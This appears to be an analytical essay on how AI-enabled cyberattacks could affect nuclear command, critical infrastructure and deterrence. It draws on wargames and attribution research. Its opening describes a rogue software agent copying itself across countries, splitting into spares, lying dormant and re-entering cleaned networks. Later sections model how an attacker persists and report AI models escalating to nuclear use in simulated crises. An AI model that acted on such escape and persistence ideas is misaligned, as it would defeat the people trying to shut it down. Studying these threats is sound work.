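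A software agent that escapes control could be harder to stop than a robot tank, which needs fuel and ammunition and so can do only limited damage. The agent could copy itself to computers in many countries, or split itself into parts with spares for each. Shutting down one data centre would not stop it, and defenders could never be certain they had found every copy. An essay in Foreign Affairs in April 2026 similarly predicts that agents could lie dormant across many sectors and then delete enough data to halt large parts of an economy.

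Dubber and Lazar argue that autonomous agents aren't too brittle to operate in networks, which follow strict rules and are easier for software to read than a battlefield. WannaCry and NotPetya, two simple self-spreading programs, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 without any ability to adapt. They also argue that a large AI model could move without being noticed, since thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from big companies without prompt detection. They doubt that an international ban would work, because states can't inspect one another's secret tools, and code leaks easily.

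The answer on brittleness is only partly convincing. NotPetya spread and destroyed data very widely, but its makers could not steer it, and it hit Russian companies too. A state that wants a concession must be able to stop the damage once its rival gives in. An agent that adapts might offer that control, but Dubber and Lazar themselves call independent decision-making in the final stage of an attack the weakest link. Writing in 2025, they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent. Models have since become much better at long tasks, so they are probably better at making those decisions now.

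Copies of the AI on the internet also matter less than the argument suggests. To restore service, a power company has to clear only its own computers and keep out the copies elsewhere, which are dangerous because they can try to get back in.

### The December 2026 cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say the flaws lie in the mathematics and have always existed, but they do not name the algorithms or reveal their methods. They say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect America's new "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate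 threat’*, takes the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent.

The newly found weaknesses do not show that an AI can now seize military command links. They are probably in older public-key algorithms, because the post-quantum standards replace algorithms of that type. Public-key algorithms let two computers that have never shared a secret communicate safely or check a digital signature. Military links have traditionally relied heavily on secret keys loaded into both ends beforehand, and launch crews check orders against sealed codes. Breaking a public-key algorithm would not reveal those keys or codes. Anthropic's July work did include a new attack on AES, the most widely used cipher for shared secret keys, but only on a weakened version.

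Codebreaking is also the wrong way to block radio communications. It lets an intruder read or forge messages, but jamming can stop them without breaking any code.

Still, the announcement is bad news for command systems in less direct ways. On 2 December the NSA (2026) told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It singled out the digital signatures that devices use to verify software updates, because some equipment cannot change its signature algorithm after purchase. Someone who could forge those signatures might get a device to install sabotaged software. The NSA also warned that adversaries are storing encrypted messages to decrypt later. Old messages about how a command network works could help an attacker build a more accurate copy to practise on, which would weaken one of the best reasons to think the ability to retaliate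 would survive.

Moving to quantum-resistant encryption will take years. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, but the federal government's deadline is 2030. If a rival found the same weaknesses in mid-2027 and could use them at once, a federal system that finished moving in mid-2030 would be vulnerable for three years. Three American agencies nevertheless saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography now in use.

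The new standards also carry a risk. Days earlier, Anthropic had published separate research on the mathematics behind two of them. It found no practical way to break either standard but became "somewhat less confident" in both over the long run. If every command channel adopts these two standards, one further discovery could affect every channel at once. Keeping some links on different mathematics, or on keys delivered by hand, would guard against this.

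### How access decays

AI also helps defenders. The companies that signed the August letter wrote that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. A defender can search its own source code, which an outside attacker often can't see. One repair to a widely used program can also protect everyone who installs the update.

For infrastructure, the hard part is installing the repair. A water company may run a controller for 20 years and be reluctant to shut down a pump to update the controller. Lee's contrast between large electricity companies and water utilities suggests that AI will widen the gap between well-funded defenders and poor ones. Nuclear command is well funded and has the NSA's help, but it also has a lot of old equipment.

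Isolating a network from the internet makes an attack harder but not impossible. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, reached an isolated Iranian enrichment plant and damaged about a thousand centrifuges before its discovery in 2010. Isolation would especially hinder an AI. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned, takes up about 500 gigabytes even when compressed and needs powerful chips, so it could not run on a substation's computers. Nor could it send instructions into an isolated network from outside. It would have to rely on a much smaller program that followed a plan made in advance.

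An attacker also loses access over time even if nobody notices it, because staff replace computers, install updates and change passwords. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance each month of losing access to any given system. After a year, it would still have access to about 28 per cent of the systems it started with. If an AI regained half of the lost systems every month, the share would settle at about 83 per cent.

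That would work very well for an attacker who wanted to threaten hundreds of towns. But an attacker that needed four particular systems at once would have all of them only 48 per cent of the time. If it could tell when it had all four, it would do better to wait for such a moment, but it might then be unable to strike when it needed to in a crisis.

### Keeping control while the owner fights back

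Once an attack begins, the owner knows about it and starts repairs. The outcome then depends on how long each repair takes and how soon the attacker can knock the system out again. If the attacker always succeeds in the end, the share of time without service is

repair time / (repair time + time until the next outage)

With invented figures, this gives:

| Repair time | Time until the attacker causes another outage | Share of time without service |
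|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 30 days | 1% |
| 6 hours | 3 days | 8% |
| 6 hours | 6 hours | 50% |
| 6 hours | 1 hour | 86% |
| 60 days, because equipment is damaged | 30 days | 67% |

In Ukraine, operators restored power within hours and the next major attack came a year later, so the hackers never had lasting control. An AI could change this mainly by shortening the time between outages. If it needed only an hour to find a new way in, power would hardly come back on before the next outage.

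After the first or second outage, the owner would disconnect the affected equipment and run it by hand where it could. That would mean giving up automation, but it would also remove the AI's access. To keep control, the attacker would have to find new openings faster than the owner closed old ones, in a network that was getting smaller and simpler. Defenders sometimes stop an attack earlier, as Ukraine did in April 2022 when it blocked one on its grid that officials said would have cut off power to about two million people.

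Recovery can also depend on luck. NotPetya wiped out most of the network of the Danish shipping company Maersk, which then reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. It recovered that quickly partly because one copy of a vital directory survived in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the machine holding it before the attack. An AI that had spent months studying the company might have delayed the attack until that machine was back online.

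An attacker whose software can physically break equipment, as in the last row of the table, does not need to keep control of it. In 2007 engineers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a large diesel generator using only commands sent over a network. A big power transformer can take a year or more to replace, so an attack that wrecked dozens of them would cause outages that removing the attacker's software would not end. Nobody has publicly shown that an intruder could do this across a whole grid, where protective devices exist to prevent such damage, and the 2016 attack on Kyiv suggests that it is hard to get right. But a very capable AI might help most with this sort of engineering problem.

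Damage of this kind would also be a poor means of coercion, because an attacker that has burnt out a city's transformers cannot offer to switch the power back on in return for a concession.

### Tests that could settle it

Experiments could test much of this disagreement. In 2018 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had utility crews try to restart an isolated grid on Plum Island, off Long Island, while a team of hackers kept attacking it. A government could repeat the exercise over several weeks with the strongest available AI as the attacker. If the crews restored essential services within a few days and kept them running, that would support the view that control is hard to hold. Fears of lasting control would gain support if the AI kept returning after the crews had disconnected and rebuilt their systems, or if it damaged equipment despite the protective devices.

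The exercise should cover several networks with different equipment, because success on one might depend on a single flaw. It should also give the defenders AI, since a test against defenders without it would exaggerate the danger.

Investigators could also go back to the utilities they cleared of Volt Typhoon and check whether the intruders have returned. If the intruders stay out of large electricity companies for years but keep returning to small water companies, Lee's division between the two would be about right. Nuclear command networks are harder to assess because only their owners can test them realistically, and an owner that found a serious flaw would have strong reasons to keep the result secret.

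## What each side can know and prove

Even if an AI could take over a rival's command network and hold it, the effect on deterrence would depend on what each government knew about that control and could prove to the other. People who trust deterrence usually picture weapons that both sides can see, such as missiles, but access to a network is not visible in the same way.

A government can show off its missiles without making them much less dangerous, because a missile that gets through can destroy a capital no matter how much the enemy knows about it. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square in front of foreign attachés and let satellites photograph its bases. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that this openness helped keep the peace, because both sides could see roughly how destructive a war would be.

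The United States and Russia have had fewer ways to check each other's arsenals since the New START treaty expired in February 2026. Its expiry also left them without a limit on their long-range weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). Talks on a replacement had not begun by late September, according to DeCamp (2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Both countries can still use satellites to count silos and submarines.

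Access to a rival's network usually works only while it is secret. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's centrifuges, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but defenders patched the flaws it used within weeks of discovering it. The controlling side cannot reveal its power in convincing detail without helping its rival to remove it, and a vague threat is no more credible than a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the "cyber commitment problem". Such access is therefore much more useful for winning a war than as a deterrent.

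### A crisis with a hidden exploit

Suppose the threatened state and the controlling side both claim a strait. Giving way would cost either of them 50, and a nuclear war in which both sides' weapons worked would cost each 1,000. Months earlier, the controlling side's AI found a flaw that should silence the rival's nuclear command 98 times in 100. In calm times that is not good enough, because a 2 per cent chance of retaliation is above the threshold of about 1 per cent. A crisis changes the calculation:

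1. Two warships collide in the strait, and both governments send reinforcements.
2. The threatened state assumes that its rival also expects to lose 1,000 in a war, so it puts the chance that the rival will fight at only 3 per cent. Standing firm has an expected cost of 30, which is better than losing 50, so it announces a blockade.
3. The controlling side expects to lose only 20 by fighting, because it sees a 2 per cent chance of retaliation. It won't give way either.
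4. The threatened state takes this firmness for a bluff and holds its position. The controlling side attacks.

Both sides would have preferred a settlement. If the threatened state had known the truth, it would have given up the strait, and the controlling side would have gained what it wanted without risking retaliation. But explaining the flaw would have let the threatened state repair it, and the controlling side would again have faced a loss of 1,000. In Fearon's theory, private information is a cause of war, and here the controlling side keeps the information private because sharing it would destroy its value.

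An attack on the command network would probably be accompanied by an attack on the nuclear forces themselves. Gartzke and Lindsay describe Canopy Wing, an alleged American Cold War programme known from documents an East German intelligence officer obtained. It included blocking Soviet communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to send submarines false orders. They doubt that anyone seriously planned to do this without also destroying the Soviet nuclear forces, because a blinded enemy would eventually recover and expect the worst.

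The outcome also depends on what the threatened state detects, which may not match what has happened. Gartzke and Lindsay set out the combinations:

| What the threatened state finds | If its command network is sound | If an intruder has compromised it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | War through misplaced confidence |
| An apparent intrusion that it cannot remove | Its rival can bluff, or it may strike in fear of losing its forces | Its rival can coerce it, or it may strike in fear of losing its forces |
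| An apparent intrusion that it thinks it has removed | Distrust and escalation | Distrust and escalation |

They think the danger is greatest between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. The strong state is more likely to get into the weak state's systems unnoticed, and the weak state may rely on threats it can no longer carry out.

Lindsay (2019) wrote that the difficulty of gaining covert control over nuclear command "cannot be overstated". That makes a real exploit less likely, but the crisis described above could happen even if a government only believed it had one. Since the controlling side can't rehearse on the live network, its 98 per cent estimate could be badly wrong. It would still make the same decisions, but would then suffer the retaliation it had discounted.

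A more suspicious threatened state might avoid the war. If it thought there was a further 3 per cent chance that its rival held a secret exploit and would fight, its expected loss from standing firm would rise to about 59, and it would give way. It would also give way to a rival that had no exploit. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that worries about secret exploits may make states more careful, but they expect states to underestimate their vulnerability.

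Very capable AI could weaken the cyber commitment problem. If an AI could find a new way in within an hour of being removed, it could black out a command post as a demonstration and still keep its hold. Gartzke and Lindsay allow for this when the victim cannot remove the intruder quickly, but they expect the advantage to be brief, and the victim could repudiate any concession once it recovered. The crisis over the strait is therefore most likely when the exploit is powerful but fragile, while lasting control is more useful for coercion.

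### Suspecting control that does not exist

A state has to prepare most serious cyberattacks inside the victim's network, whereas it can build a missile at home. It must map the system, learn how the operators work and secure a way back in, much as a spy does. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines how this overlap could turn a crisis between the United States and China into a war, and finds no foolproof way for a victim to tell spying from preparation for an attack. Heavier traffic between an intruder and its hidden software might be a sign of an attack, but ordinary spying can produce it too.

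The intruder's purpose can also change. There is some evidence that the hackers who blacked out part of Ukraine in 2015 began by spying. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, adds that even if the victim establishes that a program can only copy files, someone could install a destructive one through the same opening until the victim finds and closes it.

A state with no plans to attack still has a good reason to spy on a rival's nuclear command, which is to learn whether the rival is preparing to launch. The victim may doubt that motive, because the stolen data could include the locations of its mobile launchers and the spying got past at least some of its defences. The victim is also more likely to discover the spying in a crisis, when defenders search hardest and leaders have the least time to investigate.

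In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, officials found hackers in military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, recalled that they "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The hackers were teenagers, some of them American. Attribution would be just as hard if several rivals were trying to enter the same command network. Acton thinks China, Russia and North Korea all have reason to try to enter America's.

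Most research on past cyberattacks is more reassuring. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* reports that surveys, simulations and studies of real incidents found little link between cyberattacks and escalation, perhaps because most attacks do little damage. Leaders might also be unsure who was responsible, or decide the dispute was not worth a war. But the United States and China had not had a military crisis since they developed cyber forces in the mid-2000s, so these findings provide little evidence about the effect of an intruder in nuclear command systems during a crisis.

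A government that searches its command network and finds no intruder still can't be sure that none is there. If it puts the chance of an intruder at 20 per cent, and a search would find four intruders out of five, a search that finds nothing cuts the chance to about 5 per cent. A second such search cuts it to about 1 per cent, but only if it uses different methods, because an intruder that escaped the first search would probably escape the same search again. Even experts within one country disagree about how vulnerable its systems are. Acton cites three Russian specialists who thought that isolation probably made their country's nuclear command invulnerable to cyberattack, and another who feared that cyber weapons could paralyse it completely.

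### When equipment fails in a crisis

Acton warns that operators may blame hackers for a breakdown caused by bad design or old parts, especially if they would otherwise get the blame themselves. Even careful operators would have good reason to read the same fault differently in a crisis. Suppose a communications link fails by itself one day in 100, and an attack would certainly cut it. These invented figures show how the meaning of a failure changes:

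| Situation | Chance of an attack that day, before the failure | Chance that the failure is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| One link fails on a quiet day | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| One link fails in a crisis | 1 in 100 | 50% |
| Two independent links fail together in a crisis | 1 in 100 | 99% |
| Two links fail together in a crisis through one shared part | 1 in 100 | 50% |

If both links failed, a government that thought they were independent would be almost certain that it was under attack, well above the 75 per cent confidence required for a strike in the earlier model. But if the links shared a part without the government knowing, it should be no surer than after a single failure. The loose circuit card at F.E. Warren, which cut off 50 missiles at once, could easily have misled leaders in this way during a crisis.

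Early-warning systems have raised many false alarms. Gartzke and Lindsay list faulty components, loose circuits and a training tape that someone loaded into a live American system. War on the Rocks describes a Soviet computer malfunction that reported five incoming American missiles. In the training-tape and Soviet cases, people waited long enough to discover the mistake.

Waiting helps less when the suspected attack is a hidden intrusion. A state can recognize a false missile warning when nothing lands, but no similar event would show that its network is clean. Acton thinks a state that doubted its ability to detect intruders could rationally conclude that it might be under attack even if it saw no sign of an intrusion.

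### Hubs and shared networks

In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Jacquelyn Schneider (2026) argues that the danger depends on how a network is built. Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, distinguishes deliberate nuclear use from inadvertent and accidental use. Inadvertent use grows out of a conventional war that neither side meant to turn nuclear. Accidental use happens without any government choosing it, for example when someone misunderstands an order.

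The internet can lose many of its nodes and keep working because it has so many small ones and alternative routes between them. Nuclear command, by contrast, has only a few centres that can order a launch, partly because each extra one could also issue an unauthorised order. An attacker confident of disabling those centres for a long time would have a strong reason to strike first. Schneider considers these centres the hardest and most dangerous targets for a cyberattack.

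Missile warning once relied on a few satellites. Now many sensors send data to a small number of processing centres, where software helps to analyse it. Losing one sensor matters much less than it did, but losing a processing centre could leave a state without missile warning. An intruder might cut a centre's power, though it probably has a generator, or attack its communications links, which usually requires physical access. Schneider is most worried about false data. A few altered readings could make operators distrust everything on their screens, and forces on high alert might then launch by accident.

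Many of these sensors and centres serve conventional forces too, so a victim could mistake a conventional attack on them for the start of a nuclear one. Defense One's *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* (2021) gives the example of China hacking American forces near its coast and getting into command systems that also matter for nuclear weapons. Avin and Amadae find that shared systems often get less security scrutiny than systems their owners regard as nuclear, which can make them easier to enter.

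An attack on a civilian network can also affect military sites, which makes its purpose harder to judge. If an AI cut a region's power to extract a trade concession, a command centre there might switch to its generator, and its staff would have to guess whether they were the target.

Separating the networks would still leave some dangers. In Schneider's analysis, an attacker can be more certain of what it is hitting when nuclear systems have their own networks, which makes a deliberate first strike more tempting if those systems also depend on a few hubs. Separate networks with many small nodes resist attack best, but they are the most expensive and least efficient.

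These are predictions from network theory, and no nuclear crisis has tested them. Schneider notes that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms. The analysis may also overstate how well varied equipment protects a network, because it assumes that an attacker needs a separate exploit for each type of equipment and that each exploit takes a lot of effort to develop. AI could greatly reduce that effort.

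### Why a harmless intruder cannot prove it has left

A controlling side that never meant to attack might want to withdraw and reassure its rival. It could reveal the flaw it had used, which the rival could then confirm and repair. But if it had five ways in and revealed only four, the rival could not tell from the disclosure that a fifth remained.

Disclosing flaws can still be a meaningful sign of good faith if the flaws are hard to replace. It proves less when the owner has a more capable AI, which can find new ones faster. A team of human hackers that spent a year finding each of four flaws would give up four years of work by disclosing them, while the owner of an AI that could find another flaw by the next morning would give up almost nothing.

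Even a complete withdrawal would not end the threat, because the controlling side could return later. This commitment problem is especially hard to solve because the threatened state can't observe either the withdrawal or the return. The controlling side also has a reason to stay, because it would otherwise lose its view of the threatened state's launch preparations.

### What could be checked

Four measures might reduce these dangers. They differ in how much a state can test for itself:

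| Measure | What a state can test | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement to stay out of command networks | Whether its own searches find an intruder | That there are no intruders it has missed |
| A crisis hotline | Whether the line works and somebody answers quickly | That the answer is true |
| Third-party inspection | Whether the inspected systems were clean that day | That inspectors saw everything and leaked nothing |
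| Visible redundancy | Whether orders get through when the main links are off | That the backup links have no hidden flaw in common |

Acton concedes that nobody could verify an agreement to stay out of command networks in the usual sense, but thinks states might be able to enforce one, because an intruder would risk discovery and a response in kind. The best precedent is the 2015 agreement between Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. Three years later an American counterintelligence agency reported that Chinese activity was lower than before the agreement, and that most of it targeted defence contractors and technology and communications firms. An agreement on command networks would be harder, because states would have to agree on which shared systems to include, and a state gains far more by disarming a rival than by stealing a design.

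Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2017), in *Why the World Needs an International Cyberwar Convention*, favours a treaty, although many governments object that it would be too hard to verify. Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Such a general pledge does not commit anyone to leave a particular network alone. Acton suggests starting with a promise that only a head of state or government may approve an operation against another country's nuclear command. This would also rest on trust, but it might stop an intelligence agency from starting a crisis that its leaders had not considered.

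Hotlines help most when the suspicion is false. In 2016, after a fabricated news report of an Israeli nuclear threat, Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power. The Israeli defence ministry exposed the story as false (Johnson, 2021, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*). A private call could have done this sooner. But if a state asks whether its rival has hacked its command network, the rival will deny it whether or not it is guilty. The hotline would also need its own equipment and a way to confirm who was speaking, since an AI might imitate a leader's voice.

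*China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021), a three-year study by American and Chinese researchers, found that the two countries had no effective way to handle a crisis over such an attack, according to the South China Morning Post.

Inspection has worked for missiles because an inspector can count a missile's warheads without learning how to disable it. But an inspector who examined a command network thoroughly enough to rule out an intruder would also learn how to break into it. Inspecting the side whose AI is in control would expose that side's other hacking tools, and it could keep copies of its software elsewhere. Outside inspectors might be more acceptable at a power company or a satellite operator, where less is secret.

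Redundancy requires a rival to take the least on trust. Spare channels deter a rival only if it knows about them, so Gartzke and Lindsay think a state must somehow advertise its ability to keep working after an attack. It could hold exercises with its main links switched off and let its rival watch relay aircraft take over, without revealing any codes. Schneider also considers duplication safer than strengthening the defences of a few central hubs, because a state can never fully prove that those defences will hold.

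Suppose the threatened state in the strait crisis had shown that it had one more independent channel, which the controlling side had only a 90 per cent chance of closing. The chance of retaliation would have risen from 2 per cent to about 12 per cent, and the controlling side's expected loss from fighting would have risen from 20 to 118, so it would have preferred to lose the strait. The threatened state could have achieved this without finding the flaw or even suspecting that there was one.

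## How decision-makers behave in exercises

In the strait crisis, both governments chose the option with the smaller expected loss. Real leaders may not do this. Those who trust deterrence and those who doubt it also disagree about whether leaders who fear losing their nuclear forces would strike first. No nuclear-armed government is publicly known to have faced that choice because of hackers, so most of the evidence comes from exercises in which people, and lately AI models, play the leaders.

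### A wargame about hacked nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes the largest experiment on this question, a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. The sites included Stanford, the US Naval War College, Norway and Argentina. More than half the players had at least 15 years of professional experience, and about a quarter had worked in government.

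Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State", a nuclear power with a hostile neighbour of equal strength, "Other State". The crisis begins when Other State incites an uprising in a disputed region of Our State, claims the region and mentions its nuclear weapons. Later it invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them pre-emptively. At each stage the team wrote a plan, choosing from 16 kinds of action, and the players explained their choices in a survey.

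The researchers randomly varied whether hacking could disable either side's nuclear command. Some teams had an exploit for getting into Other State's command network. According to their briefing, it was very likely to work and would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Other teams had a vulnerability, meaning Other State had a similar exploit against them. The remaining teams had both or neither.

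| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert during the uprising | Used the exploit during the uprising | Used the exploit during the invasion | Used nuclear weapons during the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | About half as often | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | Had none | 0% |

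No team used nuclear weapons during the uprising. Nine of the 97 teams that played the invasion did, and all nine had the exploit. If about half the teams had the exploit and it made no difference, the chance that all nine would have it is well under 1 per cent. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent is much less reliable, because it comes from roughly six teams compared with three.

Having a nuclear expert did not make teams noticeably more careful. Six of the 48 teams with one used nuclear weapons, compared with three of the 49 without, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

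### What the fear of being disarmed did

The teams with only a vulnerability were in much the same position as the threatened state. An invader had crossed their border and was considering a nuclear attack, and its hackers could probably prevent a response. Yet none of these teams used nuclear weapons, and during the invasion they were the least likely to put their nuclear forces on alert. About half of their players said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear use. No team with a vulnerability, whether or not it also had an exploit, cited fear of being hacked as its reason for using nuclear weapons.

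This is the best evidence against the idea that leaders will "use them or lose them", but the players' reasons make it less reassuring. Some held back because they thought their weapons might not work, and one reported "doubts on [whether] our nuclear deterrence was real". These players reasoned as if they had already lost their forces. A government that trusted its weapons today but expected to lose them next week might feel much more pressure to fire.

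The sample is also too small to rule out a dangerous level of risk. A quarter of the 97 teams is about 24, and a group of that size would produce no strikes about one time in 20 even if 12 per cent of cabinets in this position would really strike first. In the earlier model, a controlling side facing a 4 per cent chance of retaliation starts to prefer attacking once it puts the chance of being struck first at 3 per cent.

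### Striking first with a cyberattack

Nearly all the teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability used the exploit, which counts as a first strike, once the invasion began. Some explained that they assumed their own command network was compromised and wanted to buy time. So players who feared being disarmed often struck first if they could do so without nuclear weapons.

During the uprising, the vulnerability discouraged teams from using the exploit. Teams with both used it about half as often as teams with the exploit alone. That restraint disappeared as the danger grew, so mutual vulnerability might keep hackers out of command networks in a minor crisis but not in a serious one.

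Schneider and colleagues attribute the heavy use of exploits mainly to overconfidence. The briefings described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same cautious terms, but players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability. More than 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their invasion plans anyway. Many players also thought a cyberattack on nuclear command was less escalatory than an air strike because it was covert.

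Under the model, overconfidence may not explain every attack. Suppose the exploit works 90 per cent of the time, so the chance of retaliation is 10 per cent. If a team thinks Other State has a 20 per cent chance of striking first, a disabling attack is worthwhile whenever the chance of retaliation is below about 21 per cent. Using the exploit during the invasion could then be a reasonable response to fear. If the chance of being struck first is only 2 per cent, as it might be during the uprising, the threshold falls to 3 per cent and the attack is a mistake. The teams that attacked during the uprising, and those that invented an exploit, are therefore better evidence of overconfidence than the larger number that attacked during the invasion.

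The exploit also encouraged attacks by other means. During the invasion, 43 teams wrote plans for counterforce, meaning attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on hacking Other State's command, and 19 combined hacking with air strikes or other attacks on the weapons themselves. Only four planned physical attacks without hacking. Gartzke and Lindsay had predicted this pattern.

### Giving up control to keep the deterrent

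Many teams with a vulnerability responded by delegating launch authority or automating launch. In the uprising stage, before any invasion, one team let lower-level commanders retaliate with nuclear weapons against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network. It planned to tell Other State about this, so that hacking the network would look suicidal. Another team planned to emphasise its "dead hand orders" for the same reason.

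A third team had no exploit but still planned to hack Other State's command. It also planned to announce that every nuclear site and submarine could launch on its own authority if Our State suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. The plan would have given Other State a reason to avoid a nuclear attack, but it would also have turned a conventional defeat into a nuclear war.

Schneider and colleagues do not report how many teams made such plans, so it is hard to tell how common the impulse was. The plans still matter because players who would not fire nuclear weapons themselves were willing to let a junior officer or a machine do it. A count of first strikes would miss this danger, because any launch would come later and perhaps by accident.

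The game had no opposing team, and players were not told what happened after they submitted a plan. Teams that delegated authority therefore never had to deal with a nervous commander, and teams that used their exploit never learned whether it had worked. The researchers also deliberately made the exploit stronger than they thought likely in reality, so that if even this one had no effect on a crisis, they could conclude that cyber weapons had little. The game therefore shows how people react when they are told that hackers can probably disable a nuclear force, but not whether a cabinet would believe that claim.

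### Exercises with officials

In RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise, the United States is the threatened state. China suddenly fields an AI that is better at cyber operations than anything the Americans have. In six runs, which RAND reported in March 2026, participants favoured an aggressive response.

This result can be consistent with what Schneider and colleagues found, although the two seem like opposites. An aggressive response might mean hacking China's systems, sabotaging its data centres or preparing for war, none of which requires a nuclear first strike. The cautious teams in the wargame also had no exploit to use, whereas the United States has a large cyber force, even if China's is better.

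Cyber Surprise belongs to a series called "Day After AGI". Predd and colleagues explain that a simulated national security adviser leads each discussion, and each scenario is both an immediate crisis and a sign of what advanced AI may bring. RAND's Rich Girven describes the series as a way to bring structured feedback to a largely speculative area of policy. These exercises are a good way to find gaps in a government's plans, but six discussions cannot show how often real governments would choose to attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) bases its conclusions on only four runs.

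*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger exercise in the series, with 119 participants across ten sessions about viruses designed with AI. Their recommendations depended heavily on whether they saw AI as a "game changer" or as merely amplifying existing threats, which may explain why such groups reach different answers. Burdette and Demelash's analysis of preventive attack also treats leaders' beliefs about AI as central.

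RAND's Breakwater game (April 2026) is about preventive attack, which also comes up in Intelligence Rising, a board game in which players represent governments and technology companies racing to build powerful AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time. However, the article does not give a rate, and players may be more willing to start a war in a game than real leaders would be.

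Some exercises have recruited people much closer to power than the players in most wargames. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials in each country acted as cabinet ministers. Their adversaries were criminals who had repurposed a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The officials did not have to decide whether to strike another state, so the scenario was less relevant to nuclear deterrence.

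### Lawmakers against an AI opponent

On 21 July 2026, members of two US House committees took part in an exercise run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The scenario began in the summer of 2027, with China effectively quarantining Taiwan and preparing cyberattacks on the transport networks that American forces would need. The lawmakers played the US side against an AI agent, trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, that played the Chinese side.

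Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight railways, and five involved AI or data, such as logistics software and sensors. A side won a target by placing three more tokens there than its opponent.

CSIS's *Red Kraken*, named after the agent, describes three moves:

1. The lawmakers spread their defences between old and new targets. The agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days, while railways and airports kept running.
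2. The lawmakers protected the main transport hubs. The agent attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the companies that provide IT services to shippers and the military.
3. The lawmakers kept defending a broad range of targets. The agent turned to the data and software that forecast demand and schedule cargo.

The result partly reflects the scoring rule, which favours an attacker that moves after the defender. Suppose each side has 20 tokens and the defender puts two on every target. The attacker can put five on each of four targets and win all four, while the defender wins none. The agent's success is therefore weak evidence that it was clever, though the rule isn't unreasonable, since real attackers often choose where to concentrate.

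The exercise is more useful for showing what a crisis might look like than for predicting how America would respond. A delay of a few days could matter a great deal if troops had to reach Taiwan quickly, and leaders would spend some of that time working out whether China was sending a signal, preparing for war or already attacking. The lawmakers had to allocate defences, but they did not have to decide whether to retaliate or give way, the decision that matters most for deterrence.

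### AI models as leaders

AI models can play many more games than busy officials can. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. The powers loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both models announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities.

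At least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95 per cent of the games:

| Model | Games in which it used battlefield nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Games in which it launched an all-out nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (one game) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (two games, both by accident) |

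The models never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession or withdrawal, even when they were losing. Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made an opponent back down. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. A state that expects to lose its nuclear forces also faces a deadline, so this result is relevant to its choice between striking and waiting. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that the effects of deadline and scenario cannot be fully separated.

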